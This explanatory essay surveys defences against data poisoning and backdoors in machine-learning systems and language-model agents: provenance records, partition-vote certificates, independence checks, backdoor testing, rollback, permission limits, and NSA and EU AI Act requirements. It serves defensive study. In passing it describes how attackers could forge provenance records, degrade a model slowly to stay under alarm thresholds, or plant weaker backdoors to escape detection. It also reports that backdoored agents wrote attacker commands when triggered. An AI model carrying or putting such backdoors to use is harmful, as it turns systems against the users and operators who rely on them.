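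Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, although commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger. A better test would put both kinds of poison into the same series of models, give them all the same clean training, and measure each behaviour before and after that training in a format the models already know. It would also vary the amount of pretraining text separately from model size, which neither study did.

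## Design principles for systems that learn from open data

A developer who collects data from strangers rarely knows whether an attacker will need to control a large share of it, a few hundred examples or particular sensors. No single defence works against all of these attacks. Together, the six principles below cover most cases, though each has drawbacks and fails under some conditions.

### Keep a record of origin

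A *record of origin*, or provenance, is tamper-evident information about where a data item came from and what anyone has done to it since. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues used such records to find poisoned data.

In one example, a regulator puts sensors around factories and trains a model to learn which emissions worsen a city's air. A factory that emits a harmful chemical could release it right beside the sensors on days when it expects good air, so that the model does not connect the chemical with pollution. Inspecting the sensors would reveal no fault because they would be measuring correctly, but the misleading data would all come from one factory.

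One defense against corrupted data groups the training data by source, such as a device or a factory. For each group, it trains one model with the group's data and one without, then tests both on data that the developer trusts. If leaving the group out improves the model by more than a set margin, the developer discards the group. An older method tests one example at a time, but a single example rarely changes a model enough to measure. Grouping is also faster, since with 100 examples per device it needs about a hundredth as many training runs.

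Baracaldo and colleagues set the margin by removing clean data in 20 trials, measuring how much the results changed, and taking the mean change plus one standard deviation. If those changes follow a bell curve, about one clean group in six will exceed the margin by chance and be removed from the training set. A wider margin would keep more clean groups but miss more poisoned data.

The researchers tested the method in simulations with a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. The first dataset was artificial, with 1,000 examples from ten honest devices and 200 from two dishonest ones. The defence needed at least 100 trusted examples to help. With 380, it did nearly as well as a developer who knew which devices were dishonest. In another test, with 300 trusted examples, it still improved the classifier when seven of ten devices were dishonest. Taking a median fails when most devices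 are dishonest, but this method can use the trusted data to tell which devices to believe.

The need for trusted data is also the main drawback. When seven devices were dishonest, the three honest ones supplied 300 examples, no more than the developer already had in the trusted set. In a test on handwritten 4s and 0s, the defence approached its best result with 150 trusted pictures, more than the 120 in the training set it protected. A developer with that many trusted examples might do about as well by training on them alone, but the paper does not report that comparison.

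Without trusted data, the method sets aside part of each group's data for testing, and judges each group on the data from all the others so that no source can vouch for itself. In the digit test this helped when less than 25 percent of the data was poisoned, but not at 25 percent. (Another passage of the paper claims that it still helps at 25 percent, which the results contradict.)

Two devices that send false data can also hide each other from the test. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated data in which the correct boundary between two classes is at 0. Device A puts false labels on points at 5, and device B does the same at 2.5. Together they move the boundary to 4.54. When the software leaves out A's data, the boundary moves back towards 0, and B's false points now count as mistakes. Measured accuracy drops from 89 to 78 percent, so A's data appears to be sound. The test still catches B,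 and once B's data is removed, it no longer distorts a second check of A. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore recommend checking the other devices again each time one is caught. For 1,000 devices, that could raise the number of checks from about 1,000 to the order of a million.

None of these experiments includes a forged record. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge one, because each sensor signs its data with a circuit that can't be copied and the records go into tamper-proof storage. An attacker who could forge records might spread his 200 false examples evenly over all twelve devices. Leaving out any one device would then remove genuine and false data in the same proportion, and the comparison would show almost nothing. He could also file all the false examples under a competitor's name and get the competitor's data thrown out.

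Nor does a genuine record make the data true. A thermometer that somebody has heated with a hairdryer will sign the false temperature.

Web text seldom comes with a record of who wrote it or how it has changed. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, recommends *content credentials*, signed information attached to a file about who made it and how it has changed, but adds that they do not show whether the content is true. Hashes can reveal changes to a file after somebody has checked it, but newly crawled pages have no approved version to compare them with.

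Records of where training data came from remain useful after a defence has failed. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes *poison forensics*, which starts from an attack on a working system and traces it back to the training examples responsible. With these records, the developer can then find everything else from the same source.

### Bound each source's influence

Capping ratings per account or taking the median of device updates limits what one participant can do, but users still can't tell how many false examples it would take to change a particular answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed a method for calculating this number and proving it correct.

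The developer splits the training data into k parts and trains a separate model on each. A *hash function*, a fixed calculation on an example's content, determines which part the example goes into. Every model votes on the label of a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. An inserted example lands in one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. The hash is essential because if the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one insertion near the start would move all the later examples into different parts and could change every model.

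Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The number of insertions that an answer is certain to withstand is therefore

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one subtracted from the lead first if a tie would go to the runner-up. Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. After 119 hostile insertions the result is at worst 501 to 499, and after 120 it is a tie. The answer thus withstands 119 or 120 insertions, depending on the rule for ties. To withstand 250 whatever that rule is, it would need a lead of more than 500, such as 751 to 249.

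The proof assumes nothing about what the false examples look like or whether the input contains a trigger. In an ordinary model, clean data do not contradict a backdoor. Here, 250 poisoned examples can affect at most 250 of the 1,000 models, so at least 750 are trained without the trigger. The guarantee also applies to data that are already poisoned. If they contain up to 119 false examples and the vote is 620 to 380, the same answer would have won without them. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

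The price is that each of 1,000 models sees only a thousandth of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three sets of pictures:

| Pictures | Training examples | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood for half of the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
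| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The last column counts only test pictures that the vote also classified correctly. With 1,000 models, each one learned from about 50 photographs, or five of each kind, and the vote was wrong more often than right. Adding models does not always increase protection, because weak models disagree and the winner's lead shrinks. But using too few also limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote of k models withstands only about k/2 changes, so protection against 250 insertions requires at least 500 models.

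Dividing the training data among many models reduces accuracy much less when an attacker can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then train on all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided. With 1,000 models, the vote on small photographs was 89.0 percent accurate, and 392 false labels could not change its result for half of the test pictures. This method would suit a company that pays strangers to label its own photographs, but not one that collects both photographs and labels from the web.

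When a defence relies on a vote among several models, improving the voting method may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture holds, such defences are already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. The remaining way to improve these defences would be to find models that need fewer examples.

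Levine and Feizi tested only image classifiers, and nobody seems to have published a test on language model pretraining. The largest training set in the 250-document experiment had 260 billion tokens. Splitting it among 1,000 models would give each 260 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 13 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The models would also have to vote on one token at a time, because they would rarely write the same paragraph. The service would have to run all of them for every answer. A developer could save most of the cost by fine-tuning a thousand copies of one pretrained model, but poison in the pretrained model would then affect every vote.

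The guarantee's allowance is measured in examples rather than people, so one person who posts 250 comments uses up 250 of it. A developer with reliable records of where data came from could instead assign it by source, sending everything from one website to the same model. A spammer with one site could then change only one vote, however much he posted, though the Pravda network, with its 150 or so sites, could still change 150.

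The NSA's guidance also recommends combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them. This holds if the models learn from different data, a condition the guidance doesn't mention. Ten models trained on the same poisoned web pages may well all learn the same backdoor.

### Require independent witnesses

NSA's guidance suggests trusting a web-crawled picture and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. This check is stronger when the sites are independent. If each of three unrelated sites has a 1 percent chance of carrying a false caption, the chance that all three carry one is one in a million, but it may still be 1 percent if one person owns all three.

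The protection therefore comes from the independence of the sources, which is harder to measure than the number of sites. The Pravda network's articles would pass a simple count because its sites republish the same material. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report are also a single source, though an honest one. Many connected devices may likewise belong to one owner, or one intruder may control devices that belong to many owners.

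A better test uses evidence that is hard to fake in quantity, such as real meetings between phones in a co-location graph or readings from secured meters on a power grid. For websites, a developer could count owners instead of domains, ignore copied text and give little weight to new sites. However, a patient attacker can still buy old domains from different sellers.

The guidance gives no figures for how much poisoned data its rule would stop or how much good data it would discard. The loss of good data could be large, because most pictures of a village hall or a rare beetle have appeared on only one site, and a remote weather station has no nearby stations to check its readings against. A single false item also does the most harm in these cases, so the rule would often leave a model with no information about a subject instead of false information.

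This rule depends on counting duplicates, but curation pipelines remove them, as the guidance itself recommends. A developer would have to count the independent sources of each item before deleting the copies.

### Test the mixture and the finished model

A system can behave in unexpected ways even when each of its parts has been approved, as the number lists in *Homeopathic Learning* and OpenAI's April 2025 update both showed. NSA's guidance therefore calls for validating a model again each time it takes in new data or user feedback.

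Such tests should check the same guidance's advice for cases with few poisoned examples, which is to add clean data to "outnumber" the poison until the model "forgets" it. The 250-document experiment and *Homeopathic Learning*, both later than the guidance, suggest that this is poor advice against backdoors, though it should still help against general degradation.

According to NIST, filtering data before training works better when poisoned data makes up a fairly large share of the dataset and less well against stealthy attacks, so attackers must choose between a strong effect and a low risk of discovery.

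Developers can test a finished model directly for a backdoor. In *trigger reconstruction*, software searches for a pattern that reliably makes an image classifier give the wrong label. Another method trains a second classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones, but this requires first training thousands of small models as examples. NIST notes that most such methods were developed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. Language allows far more possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a trigger can also be a topic or a style.

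A backdoor is also indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless one assumes something about the attack, according to a theoretical result by Khaddaj and colleagues that NIST cites. For example, a spam filter may have learned that an odd word means "legitimate" because a spammer planted it or because one company's invoices always contain it, and the training data can look the same either way. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which allows software to find and remove the examples that created it. An attacker who knows this may plant a weaker backdoor.

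Testing the whole data mixture also takes more compute than testing its parts, because the developer has to train the model before finding out that it is faulty. A small trial model trained on the same mixture would need less, but some backdoors appear more strongly in larger models.

### Learn with a delay and keep the means to roll back

NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, and in each the attackers relied on a system that kept updating itself. The targets were Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that collects and labels suspicious files, though the evidence that Tay was learning is weak. In the VirusTotal case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays), and the service began to misclassify that family.

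A delay between collecting data and learning from it gives other people time to challenge it, as with Wikipedia's snapshots. A security company can use the delay to compare a burst of similar files with what its analysts later find. The delay also forces an attacker to keep false data in place for longer, which the NSA's guidance gives as a purpose of any such measure.

Rolling back a poisoned model requires an old copy of the model and a list of the data that went into each version. Without that list, the next training run may learn the poison again. The guidance recommends a signed, add-only database, in which anyone who changes an item stores the new version as a separate entry. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, stops the run and audits the data. The guidance acknowledges that operators may have to delete old material, which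 an add-only database makes awkward.

Noticing that something is wrong is harder. According to the guidance, a slow change in a model's performance probably means that the world has changed, whereas an abrupt one suggests an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker who knows the rule can degrade the model slowly. Suppose an operator investigates whenever a detector misses 5 percentage points more attacks than it did the month before. Poisoned data that adds 2 points a month will never set off the alarm, and after a year the detector will miss 24 points more. Comparing each version with the original would set off the alarm in the third month, but it would also cause more false alarms, because harmless changes accumulate too.

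Delay also has drawbacks, which vary with the task. A language model loses little by learning last month's web pages next month. A home intrusion detector that waits a month to learn about a firmware update may raise false alarms that whole time, and a traffic map that waits an hour is useless. Delay does not prevent run-time manipulation, and rollback fails if a backdoor stays hidden until every saved version contains it.

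### Limit what a corrupted model can do

None of these measures can rule out poisoned data, so a developer should also plan for a model that has learned from some. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter agents wrote the attacker's command in about half of single tries when the ordinary trigger appeared. At that rate, an agent that encountered the trigger 1,000 times would write the command about 509 times. A separate check that blocked 99 percent of these commands would let about five through, whereas denying the agent permission to run programs from outside would stop them all.

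Tight permissions make an agent less capable. Requiring a person to approve each risky step preserves more of its capability, but people who see a hundred harmless requests a day may stop reading them. An automatic checker avoids this problem, but if it is a language model trained on the same web pages as the agent, it may have the same backdoor. A list of permitted commands or another fixed rule is therefore safer where practical.

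Fallback systems, such as a weather service's physics-based model, apply the same idea to forecasts, but someone has to pay for the second system and decide when to switch to it. These limits also do little when the output itself is harmful, as with flattery or a false claim about a drug. Checking claims against a knowledge graph can catch some false ones, but permission settings can't stop a chatbot from agreeing with its user.

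### What official documents ask for

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the joint guidance on May 22. The FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part. The guidance is not legally binding and is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

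Its firmest recommendations concern the custody of data, such as hashes, signatures and the add-only database. It also advises buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model contains no *known* compromised data. It says that precise methods for finding unknown poison in web-scale data are impractical to prescribe, and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". It recommends that organisations that cannot check web-crawled data avoid using them until better infrastructure for trust exists, though few developers of language models could do so and still have enough text.

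The NIST taxonomy describes attacks and defences but sets no requirements. It also states the defences' limits, concluding, for instance, that strong protection against backdoors needs more research.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the consolidated version of July 27, 2026, sets data requirements for developers of systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. They must manage training, validation and testing data by suitable practices, which must cover how they collected the data and where it came from. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's own summary of the article omits that qualification. Developers may show these qualities for each dataset or for a combination of datasets, but checking each one separately would miss a backdoor that arises only when two are combined.

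The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, which is an attempt to manipulate the training data. If a system keeps learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

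Neither article yet binds the makers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 8, postponed the duties, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies. The duties for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III now begin on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems built into products begin on August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

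Many of the systems that attackers or researchers have corrupted would probably fall outside both articles. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because it learns from the web. Being a "safety component" is one way a system can qualify as high-risk, but the Omnibus also narrows that term to parts meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that only makes a service more efficient or convenient does not count, which would seem to exclude an app that finds faster routes. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

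An outside inspector could verify some of these demands much more easily than others:

| Demand | Document | What an inspector can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | NSA | Whether the data changed after signing | Whether the data were false before |
| Record of origin | NSA, Article 10 | Whether a record exists and matches the data | Whether one party controls several sources |
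| Certificate of no known compromised data | NSA | Whether the data match a list of known poison | Poison that nobody has found |
| As few errors as possible | Article 10 | Errors in a random sample | Rare errors, and how few are possible |
| Measures against poisoning | Article 15 | Whether the developer ran tests, and whether they give the same results again | Triggers that nobody tried |
| Backup or fail-safe plan | Article 15 | Whether the system keeps working in a drill | Whether anyone would notice the need for it |

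A clean random sample is especially weak evidence against a backdoor. The largest training set in the 250-document experiment was equivalent to about 155 million documents the length of the poisoned ones. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

Checklists have a similar limit. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has documented the system's error rates and completed reports on robustness tests. An inspector can answer these reliably, but a "yes" means only that the documentation exists. To learn more, the inspector would need access to the model and the training data. They could then plant harmless marked examples in a copy of the data and check whether the developer's filters and tests find them.
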